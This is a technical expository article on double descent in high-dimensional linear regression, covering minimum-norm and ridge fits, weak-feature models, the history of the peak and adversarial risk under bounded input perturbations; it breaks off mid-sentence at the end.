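# Double descent and weak features in high-dimensional regression, and what they imply for adversarial robustness

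## Background: regression with more parameters than data, and adversarial inputs

Linear regression predicts a number, such as a house price, as a weighted sum of input variables, or features, such as floor area and age. The weights, or coefficients, are fitted to n training examples whose correct values, or labels, are known. Textbook practice keeps p, the number of fitted features, well below n. Much of modern machine learning instead uses overparameterised models, which have more fitted parameters than training examples. These models often interpolate, meaning that they reproduce every training label exactly, including any noise in the labels.

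Such models predict badly near p = n, as one would expect. The error on new examples rises to a peak at this interpolation threshold, the model size at which exact fitting first becomes possible. Past the threshold, the error often falls again as p grows, sometimes below the lowest error of any smaller model. This pattern is called double descent.

There is also a case against adding features, from research on adversarial inputs, which are inputs altered slightly to make a model go wrong. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, argued that even a linear model is vulnerable if its input has enough coordinates. If every coordinate shifts by a tiny amount in whichever direction raises the output, the effects add up. Their sum can grow in proportion to the number of coordinates while no single coordinate changes noticeably. *First-order Adversarial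 Vulnerability of Neural Networks and Input Dimension* (2018) derived slower growth, with the square root of the input dimension, for common neural networks before training. Malekzadeh Goradel, Pancino and colleagues (2026), in *The Role of Input Dimensionality in the Emergence and Targeted Control*, compared the same images at several resolutions and found adversarial examples easier to construct at the higher ones. They leave open whether the geometry of the data or the design of the networks explains this.

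*Overparameterized Linear Regression under Adversarial Attacks* (Ribeiro and Schön, 2022) is motivated by the conflict that high dimension appears both to make models vulnerable to adversarial attacks and to improve their predictions. Linear regression is a good setting for studying this conflict because both effects occur there and the errors are simple enough to calculate.

### Least squares when there are too many answers

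Let X be the table of training inputs, with n rows and p columns, y the list of n labels and β the list of p coefficients. Least squares chooses β to minimise the sum of squared training errors, ‖y − Xβ‖². Setting the derivatives to zero gives the normal equations, XᵀXβ = Xᵀy. If p is at most n and no feature is a linear combination of the others, these equations have exactly one solution. If p exceeds n, they have infinitely many, and choosing one requires a criterion other than the training error.

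The smallest case has one training example and two features. Suppose the features are (1, 2) and the label is 5, so that the coefficients must satisfy

$$\beta_1 + 2\beta_2 = 5.$$

The choices (5, 0), (3, 1) and (1, 2) all fit perfectly, as does every other point on the line through them. Their squared lengths are 25, 10 and 5. The minimum-norm fit is the coefficient vector with the smallest Euclidean length among all those that fit the training data exactly, which here is (1, 2). The three choices give different predictions for new inputs. For (2, −1), which is at right angles to the one training input, they predict 10, 5 and 0. The training example provides no information about that direction, and using the minimum-norm fit amounts to assuming that the output does not change along it.

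The same reasoning works in general. *Double Descent* (Christensen, 2024) splits any least-squares solution into a part in the space spanned by the training inputs and a part perpendicular to all of them. The perpendicular part adds length without affecting the fitted values. Dropping it leaves the minimum-norm fit, which is therefore unique. This fit is β̂ = X⁺y, where X⁺ is the Moore–Penrose pseudoinverse, a substitute for the inverse that exists for every matrix. When p ≤ n and the features are independent, the formula gives the ordinary least-squares solution, so it applies on both sides of the threshold. Christensen also proves that if gradient descent, the step-by-step method behind most machine learning, starts from all-zero coefficients and converges, it converges to the minimum-norm fit. Theorists pay so much attention to this solution partly because gradient descent finds it without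 being set up to minimize the norm.

Ridge regression makes the preference for short vectors explicit. It minimises the average squared training error plus a penalty λ‖β‖², and its solution is

$$\hat\beta_\lambda = (X^\top X + \lambda n I)^{-1} X^\top y,$$

where I is the identity matrix. In the small example this comes to (1, 2) multiplied by 5/(5 + λ). A penalty of λ = 5 halves both coefficients, so the model predicts 2.5 for the training example and no longer interpolates; λ = 0.05 gives about (0.99, 1.98). As λ goes to zero the ridge solution tends to the minimum-norm fit, and papers often call the latter "ridgeless" regression for that reason. The shrinkage is uneven when there are more examples. Along each principal direction of the training inputs, ridge multiplies the minimum-norm coefficient by s/(s + λ), where s is the mean squared spread of the inputs in that direction. Well-spread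 directions hardly change. Directions in which the data barely vary shrink almost to nothing.

### Bias, variance and the U-shaped curve

Suppose that labels follow a true function f plus noise of variance σ², and let f̂ be the function fitted to a random training sample. At a given input x, the expected squared error on a new label splits into three terms:

$$\mathbb{E}\big[(y-\hat f(x))^2\big] = \sigma^2 + \big(\mathbb{E}[\hat f(x)] - f(x)\big)^2 + \operatorname{Var}\big(\hat f(x)\big).$$

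A regression model's expected squared error on new data is the sum of three terms. The first is noise that no model can predict. The second is the squared bias, the error apart from noise that would remain after averaging the fits from very many training sets. The third is the variance, which measures how much the fit changes from one training set to another.

A model with few features cannot follow f closely, so it has high bias. Extra features lower the bias but leave more coefficients to estimate from the same n examples, so the variance rises. Their sum forms a U-shaped curve, which is lowest at an intermediate number of features. Statisticians based practical advice on this curve. Breiman and Freedman (1983), in *How Many Variables Should Be Entered in a Regression Equation?*, calculated that the best number of regressors is a small fraction of the number of data points. Breiman (1992),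 in *The Little Bootstrap and Other Methods for Dimensionality Selection in Regression*, still held that when there are many predictors, a least-squares fit on all of them is rarely wise and an equation with a few variables will usually be more accurate.

*From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) points out that double descent does not contradict the decomposition above. The decomposition is an identity, so it holds for models of any size. The U-shaped curve depends on the further assumption that variance keeps rising with the number of parameters. For the minimum-norm fit, this assumption fails once p exceeds n.

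### Why the fit is unstable at the threshold and steadier beyond it

Suppose we add a second training example, with features (1, 2.1), to the small one above, and the true coefficients are (1, 2). Without noise, the two labels would be 5 and 5.2. We now have two equations for two unknowns, so p = n, and exactly one pair of coefficients fits. If noise raises the second label by 0.1, to 5.3, subtracting the first equation from the second gives 0.1β₂ = 0.3, and the solution changes from (1, 2) to (−1, 3). Because the two inputs are nearly parallel, fitting a small change in one label requires a large change in the coefficients.

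The singular values of the matrix X measure how strongly it stretches vectors along each of a set of perpendicular directions, and the pseudoinverse divides by them. Label noise of variance σ² therefore adds, on average, σ² times the sum of 1/d² to the squared error of the coefficients, where d runs over the nonzero singular values. In the example with two features, the smaller singular value is about 0.031, and the sum is 1,041.

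Adding a third feature that has no effect on the true labels, with value 1 for the first example and −1 for the second, changes the minimum-norm fit to the noisy labels to about (0.99, 2.03, −0.05). The fit still interpolates, but the third feature absorbs most of the noise, and the other two coefficients return almost to their true values. The smaller singular value rises to 1.41, and the sum of 1/d² drops from 1,041 to about 0.6.

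These numbers are extreme because the two inputs were nearly identical, but random features produce milder versions of the same effect. Its size depends on how much of each example's feature vector is orthogonal to the vectors of the other n − 1 examples. When p = n, those other vectors leave only one dimension free, and a random vector's component along one dimension is often close to zero. When p = 2n, they leave n + 1 dimensions free, and a random vector's component across that many dimensions is almost never tiny. When there are far fewer features than examples, the same argument applies with rows and columns swapped, since each feature varies in many ways that the others do not. Near-zero singular values are therefore a problem mainly around p = n.

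McKelvey (2023), in *Analysis of Interpolating Regression Models and the Double Descent Phenomenon*, derives both the location of the peak and the double-descent shape from the behaviour of the smallest singular value. Measurements for linear regression in *Phenomenology of Double Descent in Finite-Width Neural Networks* (2022) agree, showing that the ratio of the largest to the smallest eigenvalue diverges at the peak because the smallest comes close to zero. *What Interpolators Store and What They Express* (2026) describes the peak more plainly as the point where the fit must pass through every noisy label with the fewest possible degrees of freedom.

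Beyond the peak, as features are added, the coefficient vector of the shortest exact fit can only get shorter or keep the same length (norm). Any exact fit with p features remains available with p + 1, since the new coefficient can be zero. According to the summary of earlier work in *Double descent for least-squares interpolation on contaminated data* (2026), this extra freedom gives a smaller norm, which acts like regularisation and reduces the variance. Belkin, Hsu and colleagues (2018), in *Reconciling modern machine learning practice and the bias-variance trade-off*, illustrate this with ten data points on a line. They fitted the points exactly, first with 40 randomly generated features and then with 4,000. The norm, after scaling for the number of features, fell from about 695 to about 159, and the fitted curve looked much smoother.

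A second descent is not guaranteed. With more features than examples, the data determine only n of the p directions, and the minimum-norm fit is zero in the rest. The fit misses any true signal in those directions, which adds a bias that can grow with p. Whether this bias outweighs the fall in variance depends on the noise and on how much signal the added features carry.

### How the curve came to be known

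Breiman and Freedman assumed Gaussian features and calculated the prediction error exactly, but only for p up to n, so their results did not show the second descent. In *Two models of double descent for weak features*, Belkin, Hsu and Xu (2020) extended the calculation for the same model to p > n. The expected error is infinite around p = n and then falls as p increases.

Physicists had meanwhile found the same peak, usually in learning curves, which plot error against the number of examples n for a fixed number of features p. Later work drew feature curves, which fix n and increase p. Both show a peak at n = p because the ratio of n to p is mainly what matters. According to *A Brief Prehistory of Double Descent* (Loog, Viering and colleagues, 2020), Vallet and co-workers demonstrated double descent in learning curves in 1989, using artificial data and the pseudoinverse solution. A companion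 paper, *Solving the problem of overfitting of the pseudo-inverse solution for classification learning* (Vallet, Cailton and Refregier, 1989), connected the overfitting with the spread of the eigenvalues of the data's covariance matrix, which is close to the modern explanation. A year later Opper and co-workers proved, for particular settings in the limit of many features, that the pseudoinverse solution improves away from the peak.

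Krogh and Hertz, in *Dynamics of Generalization in Linear Perceptrons*, solved a related model in the same period, a single linear unit that learns to imitate a "teacher" with fixed weights. Without noise, the unit can imitate the teacher perfectly once it has as many examples as it has inputs. Noise in the learning process adds an error proportional to the average inverse eigenvalue of the input correlation matrix. This error diverges as the number of examples falls towards the number of inputs.

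Pattern-recognition researchers called the effect "peaking". Loog and colleagues credit Duin with the first feature curves of this shape on real data, in 2000. They also report that Skurichina and Duin had shown by experiment in 1998 that adding purely random features can improve a classifier when p = n, as with the third feature in the example above. The same literature also contained remedies. The review *The Shape of Learning Curves* (2021) attributes the peak to model instability and notes that regularisation can avoid it.

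In 2018, Belkin and colleagues joined the classical U and the descent beyond it into one curve and looked for that curve in many kinds of model. *On the Bias-Variance Tradeoff* (2019) credits them with the term "double descent". In one experiment they trained a classifier on 10,000 images of handwritten digits, using randomly generated features. The classifier had no predictive ability at 10,000 features, but with many more it beat the best model with fewer than 10,000. They found similar curves for random forests (averages of many decision trees) and for small neural networks. They suggested that the pattern might have gone unnoticed because classical statistics mostly worked with small, fixed sets of features, and because the regularisation routinely used elsewhere hides the peak.

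Loog and colleagues responded to that last suggestion in their letter, objecting that the peak had been noticed before. They granted that the results for neural networks and random forests went significantly further than the old ones. This division of credit seems fair, because the older papers mostly concern the peak and how to get rid of it. The newer claim was that performance may be best past the peak, and that this holds across many kinds of model.

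Wilson (2025), in *Deep Learning is Not So Mysterious or Different*, goes further and argues that double descent is neither new nor peculiar to deep learning. His evidence includes a linear model with weakly informative features, each equal to the label plus independent noise, whose error curve has the same shape as that of a large image-recognition network. Wilson attributes this to a "soft inductive bias", meaning that the model can represent almost anything but is biased toward simple solutions among those that fit the data, just as minimum-norm regression selects the shortest coefficient vector that fits. He also calls the bias-variance "trade-off" a misnomer, because some flexible models have both low bias and low variance. The argument is hard to dispute for linear regression, given results that are more than thirty years old. It is weaker for deep networks, because two curves of the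 same shape could have different causes, and a trained network's bias toward simplicity is much harder to specify than the length of a coefficient vector.

### Attacks and the two kinds of risk

Research on adversarial inputs began with classifiers, where an attack succeeds if it changes the answer to a wrong one. In a well-known example, Goodfellow and colleagues altered a photograph imperceptibly and changed the label that an image-recognition network gave it. A regression model predicts a number instead of a class, so an attack's success depends on how large an error it causes.

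The standard risk of a fitted coefficient vector β̂ is its expected squared error on a fresh, unaltered example (x, y):

$$R(\hat\beta) = \mathbb{E}\big[(y - x^\top\hat\beta)^2\big].$$

For the adversarial risk, an attacker who knows x, y and β̂ adds to x the change Δ that does the most damage, subject to a limit ε on its size:

$$R^{\mathrm{adv}}(\hat\beta) = \mathbb{E}\Big[\max_{\|\Delta\|\le\varepsilon}\big(y - (x+\Delta)^\top\hat\beta\big)^2\Big].$$

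Ribeiro and Schön use this definition with a general family of measures of the size of Δ, two of which matter most. An ℓ2 attack limits the Euclidean length of Δ. An ℓ∞ attack limits the largest change to any single coordinate, so the attacker can change every coordinate by the full allowance at once. Both attacks occur after training, on data not used to fit the model. When ε = 0, the adversarial risk equals the standard risk.

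The minimum-norm fit in the first example has weights (1, 2), and its training input (1, 2) has label 5. With ε = 0.1, the best ℓ∞ attack adds 0.1 to both features and moves the prediction by 0.1 + 0.2 = 0.3. The best ℓ2 attack makes a change of total length 0.1, with more of it on the second feature, and moves the prediction by about 0.22. The gap is small with two features, but it can grow with the number of features. With p features, an ℓ∞ attack of radius ε can make changes of Euclidean length up to ε√p, which for 10,000 features is a hundred times what an ℓ2 attack of the same radius allows. A value of ε therefore means little without the type of attack and the number of features.

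The definition of adversarial risk keeps the label y fixed while the input changes. For classifiers, Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues distinguish three conventions. The first counts any change of prediction as a success for the attacker, the second compares the new prediction with the true class of the altered input, and the third compares it with the true class of the original. The three nearly agree if the classifier is accurate and the change is too small to alter the true class. Adversarial risk in regression follows the third convention, and the choice matters. If the true rule is linear, altering the input also alters its true value under that rule, but the prediction is still scored against the old label. As a result, every linear predictor, including the one with the true coefficients, has an adversarial risk above σ² unless the true coefficients are all zero.

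## Two models with randomly chosen weak features

In *Two models of double descent for weak features*, Belkin and colleagues work out when the test error at the end of the second descent is lower than that of the best small model. Their data have D features, and an analyst fits a model to p of them without knowing which ones matter.

### The Gaussian model

The simpler of the two models has independent standard normal features x₁, …, x_D and the label

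$$y = \sum_{j=1}^{D} x_j\beta_j + e,$$

where e is normal noise of variance σ². The analyst picks a subset T of p features, computes the minimum-norm fit on those, and sets the other D − p coefficients to zero. Let β_T hold the true coefficients of the chosen features and β_{T^c} those of the omitted ones. Because the features are independent, the chosen ones carry no information about the rest, so the omitted features act as extra noise in the labels. The total noise that the fit faces has variance

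$$\tau^2 = \|\beta_{T^c}\|^2 + \sigma^2 .$$

Averaged over training sets, the standard risk is

$$R = \begin{cases} \tau^2\left(1+\dfrac{p}{n-p-1}\right) & p \le n-2,\\[2mm] \infty & n-1\le p\le n+1,\\[1mm] \|\beta_T\|^2\left(1-\dfrac{n}{p}\right)+\tau^2\left(1+\dfrac{n}{p-n-1}\right) & p\ge n+2.\end{cases}$$

The top line is Breiman and Freedman's. The formula is exact for every n, p and D, not just for large samples.

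The bottom line takes a few steps to derive. All features are independent with variance one, so a coefficient error of a given size adds the same amount to the risk in every direction, and the risk equals σ² plus the expected value of ‖β − β̂‖². The omitted coefficients are estimated as zero and contribute ‖β_{T^c}‖², which together with σ² makes τ². The rest of the risk comes from the error in the chosen coefficients.

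Let X_T be the n × p table of chosen features. The training labels are X_Tβ_T + η, where the entries of η combine the noise with the omitted features and have variance τ². Applying the pseudoinverse gives

$$\beta_T-\hat\beta_T = (I-\Pi)\beta_T - X_T^{+}\eta,$$

where Π is the projection onto the row space of X_T, the n-dimensional space that the training inputs span. The vector (I − Π)β_T is perpendicular to that space and X_T⁺η lies inside it, so by Pythagoras their squared lengths add.

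Normal features have no preferred direction, so the row space is a uniformly random n-dimensional subspace of the p-dimensional space. The projection Π therefore keeps, on average, a share n/p of the squared length of any fixed vector. The fit misses the signal part, (I − Π)β_T, whose squared length averages (1 − n/p)‖β_T‖².

The noise part, X_T⁺η, has expected squared length τ² times the expected trace of (X_TX_Tᵀ)⁻¹. The i-th diagonal entry of this inverse is 1/‖rᵢ‖², where rᵢ is the part of example i's feature vector perpendicular to the feature vectors of the other n − 1 examples. Since rᵢ lies in a space of p − n + 1 dimensions, ‖rᵢ‖² follows a chi-squared distribution with p − n + 1 degrees of freedom. The reciprocal of a chi-squared variable with k degrees of freedom has mean 1/(k − 2) if k exceeds 2, and an infinite mean otherwise. When p > n + 1, the n diagonal entries therefore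 add up to n/(p − n − 1) on average, which completes the formula.

The risk is an average over training sets, and near p = n it is infinite because of rare sets in which two directions nearly coincide. Any single fit still has finite error with probability one. Away from the threshold, the average also describes single fits well. Belkin and colleagues prove that, for a fixed ratio p/n other than one, the squared coefficient error concentrates in a narrow range as the sample grows.

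### Forty examples and a hundred features

Now let the analyst choose T at random, with every subset of size p equally likely. The chosen features then carry p/D of the signal ‖β‖² on average. Up to p = n − 2, the risk becomes

$$R = \left(\Big(1-\frac{p}{D}\Big)\|\beta\|^2+\sigma^2\right)\left(1+\frac{p}{n-p-1}\right),$$

and from p = n + 2 onwards it is

$$R = \|\beta\|^2\left(1-\frac{n}{D}\Big(2-\frac{D-n-1}{p-n-1}\Big)\right)+\sigma^2\left(1+\frac{n}{p-n-1}\right).$$

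In the second formula, p appears only in denominators, so each added feature lowers the risk, up to p = D. Whether the full model is the best overall depends on the noise. Compared with using no features and always predicting zero, fitting all D features removes ‖β‖²·n/D from the risk and adds σ²·n/(D − n − 1). The full model has the lower risk when the signal-to-noise ratio ‖β‖²/σ² exceeds D/(D − n − 1).

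Belkin and colleagues plot the case D = 100, n = 40, ‖β‖² = 1 and σ² = 1/25. The signal-to-noise ratio is 25, well above the 1.7 that the condition requires. The table gives the formula's values for random selection and for selecting features in order of importance, a method discussed below.

| Features fitted, p | Risk, random selection | Risk, most important first |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.04 | 1.04 |
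| 14 | 1.40 | 0.12 |
| 20 | 1.72 | 0.13 |
| 38 | 25.7 | 1.94 |
| 39–41 | infinite | infinite |
| 42 | 25.4 | 2.03 |
| 60 | 1.57 | 0.47 |
| 80 | 0.89 | 0.58 |
| 100 | 0.67 | 0.67 |

With random selection, the risk rises from the first feature and falls only after the threshold, so the curve has one descent instead of two. The best model below the threshold uses no features. More generally, differentiating the formula for p ≤ n − 2 shows that the risk rises with p whenever 1 + σ²/‖β‖² is greater than (n − 1)/D, which always holds if there are at least as many features as examples. Adding a randomly chosen feature removes only 1/D of the signal from the noise, which is too little to offset the added error from estimating one more coefficient.

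For p ≥ 42, the risk in this example simplifies to 0.24 + 25.2/(p − 41). It first falls below 1.04, the risk of always predicting zero, at p = 73. Every smaller nonempty model predicts worse than a constant zero.

Even the full model predicts poorly. Its risk is 0.67, while the best possible risk is 0.04. About 0.60 of the model's risk is signal that the fit misses because 40 examples span only 40 of the 100 directions. The model is therefore far from benign overfitting, in which fitting noisy labels exactly adds almost no risk. Using many features makes sense here because the full model is the best of a poor set when there are only 40 examples and no knowledge of which features to prefer.

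### When the analyst knows which features matter

Suppose instead that the analyst adds features in decreasing order of β_j². Belkin and colleagues call this "prescient" selection, and Breiman and Freedman had studied it for small p. Let β_j² be proportional to 1/j², again with ‖β‖² = 1. The first feature alone then carries 61% of the signal, and the first 14 carry 96%. The risk falls steeply to its minimum of about 0.12 at p = 14 and peaks at the threshold as before. It then falls to 0.44 near p = 53 and climbs again to 0.67 at p = 100. The late features contribute almost nothing, but each one adds a dimension over which the minimum-norm fit spreads signal that belongs to the early features.

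The classical advice to use a small fraction of n is therefore right for this problem, by a wide margin. Both selection rules end at the same full model with the same risk, and differ only in the smaller models available along the way. The second descent gives the better model only when the analyst has no good small model to choose. Belkin and colleagues associate random selection with image and speech recognition, where features are plentiful and individually weak, and informed selection with scientific and medical work, where people choose variables based on their understanding of the subject.

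They measure weakness by

$$\mu = \max_j \frac{|\beta_j|}{\|\beta\|},$$

which lies between 1/√D, when all coefficients are equally large, and 1, when a single feature carries the whole signal. In the example with D = 100, equal coefficients give μ = 0.1, while the 1/j² pattern gives μ = 0.78.

The average curve for random selection does not depend on μ at all. It depends on β only through its length, so strong and weak features give the same averages. The role of μ is to bound how far a single random draw can stray from the average. Belkin and colleagues show that, with probability at least 1 − 2e^{−t}, the share of the signal in the chosen features differs from p/D by at most

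$$\sqrt{2\Big(\mu^2-\frac1D\Big)\min\Big\{\frac pD,\,1-\frac pD\Big\}\,t}\;+\;\frac{2\mu^2t}{3}.$$

For equal coefficients the square root is zero, and with t = 3 the bound is 0.02 with about 90% confidence. With the 1/j² pattern the bound exceeds 1 at p = 50 and is therefore uninformative. This is reasonable, because half of all subsets of fifty features miss the one feature that carries most of the signal. Prescient selection also loses its advantage when the features are weak. If all coefficients have the same size, every ordering of the features is equally good, so the prescient curve coincides with the random one.

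Most real problems lie between these cases. *Surprises in High-Dimensional Ridgeless Least Squares Interpolation* (Hastie, Montanari and colleagues, 2019) studies a version in which the share of the signal left out of the model shrinks as (1 + p/n)^{−a}, so a larger a means that the early features carry more of the signal. The analysis lets n and p grow together and does not need normal features, only independent ones with equal variances and enough finite moments. If a is at most 1 + 1/SNR, where SNR is the signal-to-noise ratio, no model below the threshold beats predicting zero. If the SNR also exceeds 1, some model above the threshold does, so the best model overall interpolates. For larger a, small models become competitive. Unlike with random selection from a finite stock, the risk in this version eventually rises again as p/n grows, so using as many features as possible is no longer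 best, even when the best model interpolates.

Meyer, Yilmaz and colleagues (2026), in *Shaping double descent in quantum extreme learning through model design*, give a condition on the strength of correlations between features under which the peak stays at p = n, and warn that it can shift if the condition fails.

### Waves on a circle

The other model of Belkin and colleagues replaces the normal features with something much more structured. Take D equally spaced points on a circle and a function that assigns a number to each. Any such function is a sum of D waves of different frequencies, and the discrete Fourier matrix F converts the amplitudes of the waves, β, into the values of the function, Fβ. The entries of F are

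$$F_{jk}=\frac{1}{\sqrt D}\,e^{-2\pi i (j-1)(k-1)/D}.$$

The analyst sees the function at a random set S of points and fits a random set T of waves. Each point enters S with probability n/D and each wave enters T with probability p/D, independently, so n and p are now expected sizes. There is no label noise. The fitted amplitudes on T are the pseudoinverse of F_{S,T} applied to the observed values, where F_{S,T} is the part of F with rows S and columns T. The other amplitudes are set to zero. (The paper prints the subscript S on the fitted amplitudes, but it should be T, because the amplitudes correspond to columns.) Belkin and colleagues also average over the true amplitudes, which they assume are uncorrelated and equally strong, with squared magnitudes that sum to one in expectation.

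The error is ‖β − β̂‖². Since F preserves lengths, this equals the squared error of the reconstructed function summed over all D points, including those already observed. Setting β̂ = 0 gives an error of 1.

For p > n, write A for F_{S,T} and B for F_{S,T^c}, the part of the observed rows that belongs to the omitted waves. As in the Gaussian model, the error consists of the signal outside the row space of A and the disturbance from the omitted waves. Averaging over β turns both into traces:

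$$\mathbb{E}\|\beta-\hat\beta\|^2 = 1-\frac1D\operatorname{tr}(A^{+}A)+\frac1D\operatorname{tr}\big((AA^*)^{-1}BB^*\big),$$

where the star denotes the conjugate transpose. The trace of the projection A⁺A is the number of observed points, which is close to n. The rows of F are perpendicular and have length one, so AA* + BB* = I, and BB* can give way to I − AA*. The last trace becomes tr((AA*)⁻¹) − n, and the error is

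$$1-\frac{2n}{D}+\frac1D\operatorname{tr}\big((AA^*)^{-1}\big).$$

The rest of the analysis depends on the eigenvalues of AA*, especially how close they come to zero. Farrell (2010), in *Limiting Empirical Singular Value Distribution of Restrictions of Unitary Matrices*, found their limiting distribution. If one deletes random rows and columns from a large Fourier matrix, the singular value distribution of the remaining matrix depends only on the fractions of rows and columns deleted, and it is the same as for a unitary matrix drawn uniformly at random. With n/D = 1/4, the lower edge of the eigenvalue distribution rises from zero at p = n to about 0.07 at p/D = 1/2 and 0.44 at p/D = 0.9.

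In the limit, the average reciprocal eigenvalue is (D − n)/(p − n), which gives

$$\mathbb{E}\|\beta-\hat\beta\|^2\;\to\;1-\frac nD\left(2-\frac{D-n}{p-n}\right).$$

When n, p and D are large, this is the Gaussian formula with σ = 0. Belkin and colleagues give a different expression in their Theorem 3, with the last fraction multiplied by p/D. At n/D = 1/4 and p/D = 1/2, the printed expression gives a risk of 0.875, while the Gaussian formula gives 1.25. With the same n/D, both give 0.75 at p = D.

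The additional factor appears to be a mistake. With a single observed point, AA* is the squared length of one row restricted to the chosen columns. Every entry of F has absolute value 1/√D, so this squared length is p/D and its reciprocal is D/p. The formula (D − n)/(p − n) agrees with that for n = 1 and large p, whereas the printed one gives about 1. The corrected risk still diverges at p = n and falls until p = D. But with a quarter of the points observed and half of the waves fitted, it is 1.25, which is worse than predicting zero, while the printed formula gives 0.875, which would be better. With that many points, the fit beats predicting zero only once it includes more than 62.5% of the waves.

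Xu, Shen and Zhao (2026), in *Double Descent for Random Fourier Series Models*, derive the limit without the additional factor. They also fix a gap in the original proof, which assumes that every submatrix of F has the largest rank its shape allows. This is false for D = 4, because rows 1 and 3 with columns 1 and 3 form a block of four equal numbers, which has rank one. They use a generalised inverse that also works for such submatrices, and show that these submatrices do not affect the limit.

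Their main addition is to cover p < n and noisy labels. With noise scaled so that its total squared length over all D points averages σ², the limits are

$$\begin{aligned} p>n:&\quad 1-\frac{2n}{D}+(1+\sigma^2)\,\frac{n(D-n)}{D(p-n)},\\ p<n:&\quad 1-\frac{2p}{D}+(1+\sigma^2)\,\frac{p(D-p)}{D(n-p)}. \end{aligned}$$

The original proof fails when p < n because a fixed share of the eigenvalues of BB* equals exactly one, which makes the sums in the proof infinite. Xu and colleagues drop those eigenvalues from the sum and account for them separately. Their simulations with D = 512 and D = 1,024 match the theory closely.

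The Fourier model can have a first descent, unlike the Gaussian model. Without noise, the descent appears once the sample covers more than half of the circle. At n/D = 0.8, the risk falls from 1 to 0.8 as p/D goes from 0 to 0.4, diverges at p/D = 0.8, and then falls to 0.2 at p = D. The models differ because the circle has only D points, so a large sample includes most of the points where error is measured, while in the Gaussian model every test input is new.

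Noise also harms the full model less in the Fourier model than in the Gaussian model. Xu and colleagues describe the choice between small and large models as depending on both the noise level σ² and n/D, but by their own formulas it depends only on σ²: the full model has the lowest risk when σ² < 1, and predicting zero is best when σ² > 1. The corresponding boundary in the Gaussian model is stricter, at a signal-to-noise ratio of about D/(D − n). At p = D the observed rows of the Fourier matrix are exactly perpendicular, so the fit does not amplify noise, whereas Gaussian feature vectors always overlap a little.

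### What remains once the penalty is tuned

An obvious objection is that no careful statistician would fit 40 coefficients to 40 noisy examples without a penalty. If the peak exists only because the analyst didn't regularise, double descent is due more to a bad estimator than to the number of features.

The objection is correct about the peak itself. *Optimal Regularization Can Mitigate Double Descent* (Nakkiran, Venkat and colleagues, 2020) considers ridge regression on a random p-dimensional projection of D independent normal features, with the penalty chosen to minimise the expected risk. It proves that this risk never increases with p, for any true coefficients, noise level or sample size. Selecting p features at random gives the same expected risk at any given penalty, because that risk is linear in the share of the signal captured, which averages p/D either way. The theorem therefore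 covers random selection too.

With λ defined as before, the best penalty is

$$\lambda = \frac{D}{n}\cdot\frac{\tau^2}{\|\beta\|^2}, \qquad \tau^2=\Big(1-\frac pD\Big)\|\beta\|^2+\sigma^2 .$$

(Nakkiran and colleagues give the penalty with an additional factor D/p.) The penalty shrinks as p grows, because fewer omitted features act as noise. Under random selection, the expected risk depends on β only through its length, so we can treat the coefficients as uncorrelated random numbers with equal variance. Ridge with this penalty is then the best of all predictors that are linear in the training labels. Adding a feature cannot make the best such predictor worse, because the predictor that leaves the feature out is still available. The risk curve is therefore monotone.

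For large n and p, Hastie and colleagues give the tuned risk in closed form. With γ = p/n and s = (p/D)‖β‖², it is

$$\tau^2+\frac{s}{2\gamma}\left(\sqrt{(1-\gamma+\lambda)^2+4\gamma\lambda}-(1-\gamma+\lambda)\right).$$

In the case with forty examples and a hundred features, this comes to about 0.98, 0.92, 0.85, 0.77 and 0.66 at p = 20, 40, 60, 80 and 100. The curve descends once, from 1.04 to its minimum at p = D, with no peak at p = 40.

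The case for many features therefore still holds with a tuned penalty, and in one respect it is stronger, because every additional feature helps. Without a penalty, going from 0 to 60 features makes predictions worse, and an analyst needs more than 72 to gain anything. With the penalty, the threshold is no longer special, and there is no longer any reason to think that interpolation itself produces the benefit.

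At p = D, the tuned penalty improves the risk only from 0.667 to 0.664. This supports a practical point by Belkin and colleagues, that using all the features avoids the need to control the penalty precisely. But the point depends on low noise. If σ² rises to 1, as large as the signal, the minimum-norm fit on all 100 features has a risk of 2.28, worse than the 2.00 from predicting zero, while tuned ridge achieves about 1.82. Tuning is also not very difficult. Hastie and colleagues prove that choosing λ by leave-one-out cross-validation, which predicts each example from a fit to the others, is as good as the ideal choice for large samples.

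However, tuning the penalty is no substitute for knowing which features are useful. The prescient model with 14 features and no penalty has a risk of 0.12, far below anything ridge achieves with random selection. And when features are added in order of usefulness, adding more can raise the risk even with the best penalty. Hastie and colleagues computed the tuned curve for their decaying signal with a = 2 and found its minimum near p = n, where the unpenalised risk is infinite. Ridge applies the same penalty to every coefficient, so late features with little signal dilute early ones with a lot. Ridge with one common penalty is no longer the best predictor here, so the argument that a best predictor can ignore a useless feature does not apply.

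For other data, risk is lowest with many features and almost no penalty. In what Hastie and colleagues call the latent-space model, a few hidden variables determine the label, and each feature is a noisy measurement of a combination of them. Additional features help average out the measurement noise, so the risk keeps falling as p/n grows. When p is much larger than n, the best λ tends to zero even if the labels are noisy, because the independent noise in the features already acts like a ridge penalty and adding an explicit one only introduces bias.

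Simon, Karkada and colleagues (2023) reach a related conclusion for randomly generated features of the input in *More is Better in Modern Machine Learning*. With a tuned ridge penalty, the risk falls with every additional feature for any target function, not only for data without a preferred direction. Their derivation assumes that certain functions of the data behave like independent normal variables, and they check this against experiments. They also identify a class of problems in which near-optimal predictions require a training error far below the test error, and show that standard image-recognition tasks belong to this class for one type of model. On such problems, a large penalty makes predictions substantially worse, and tuning would choose a fit close to the minimum-norm one.

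The guarantee for tuned ridge does not extend to every problem. Nakkiran and colleagues constructed a two-feature problem in which tuned ridge gets worse with more data: the expected risk rises from below 8.157 with one example to above 8.179 with two. One feature predicts the label perfectly and the other, which rarely appears, comes with very large noise, but ridge applies the same penalty to both. Tuning worked better in their experiments. In a random-feature classifier trained on 500 images of clothing, the best penalty removed the peak in test error as the number of features grew. In five-layer convolutional networks trained to recognise 100 kinds of object, tuning weight decay, the neural-network counterpart of ridge, made test error fall almost steadily with network size, though the best setting varied with size.

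## Random-feature regression and its separate sources of variance

In the weak-feature models, each added feature gives the fit another coefficient and also removes some noise from the labels. Adlam and Pennington (2020), in *Understanding Double Descent Requires a Fine-Grained Bias-Variance Decomposition*, moved away from linear regression because enlarging a linear model always changes its input data too. They also wanted a model with sources of randomness besides the training data, just as a neural network has random initial weights.

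### The model

A random-feature model is a two-layer network with a random first layer that never changes. Regression fits only the second layer. In Adlam and Pennington's version, each input x has D independent standard normal coordinates, and its label is

$$y = \frac{x^\top\beta}{\sqrt D} + e,$$

where e is noise of variance σ². The entries of β are standard normal too, so the signal has variance one and the signal-to-noise ratio is 1/σ². The first layer turns x into p features,

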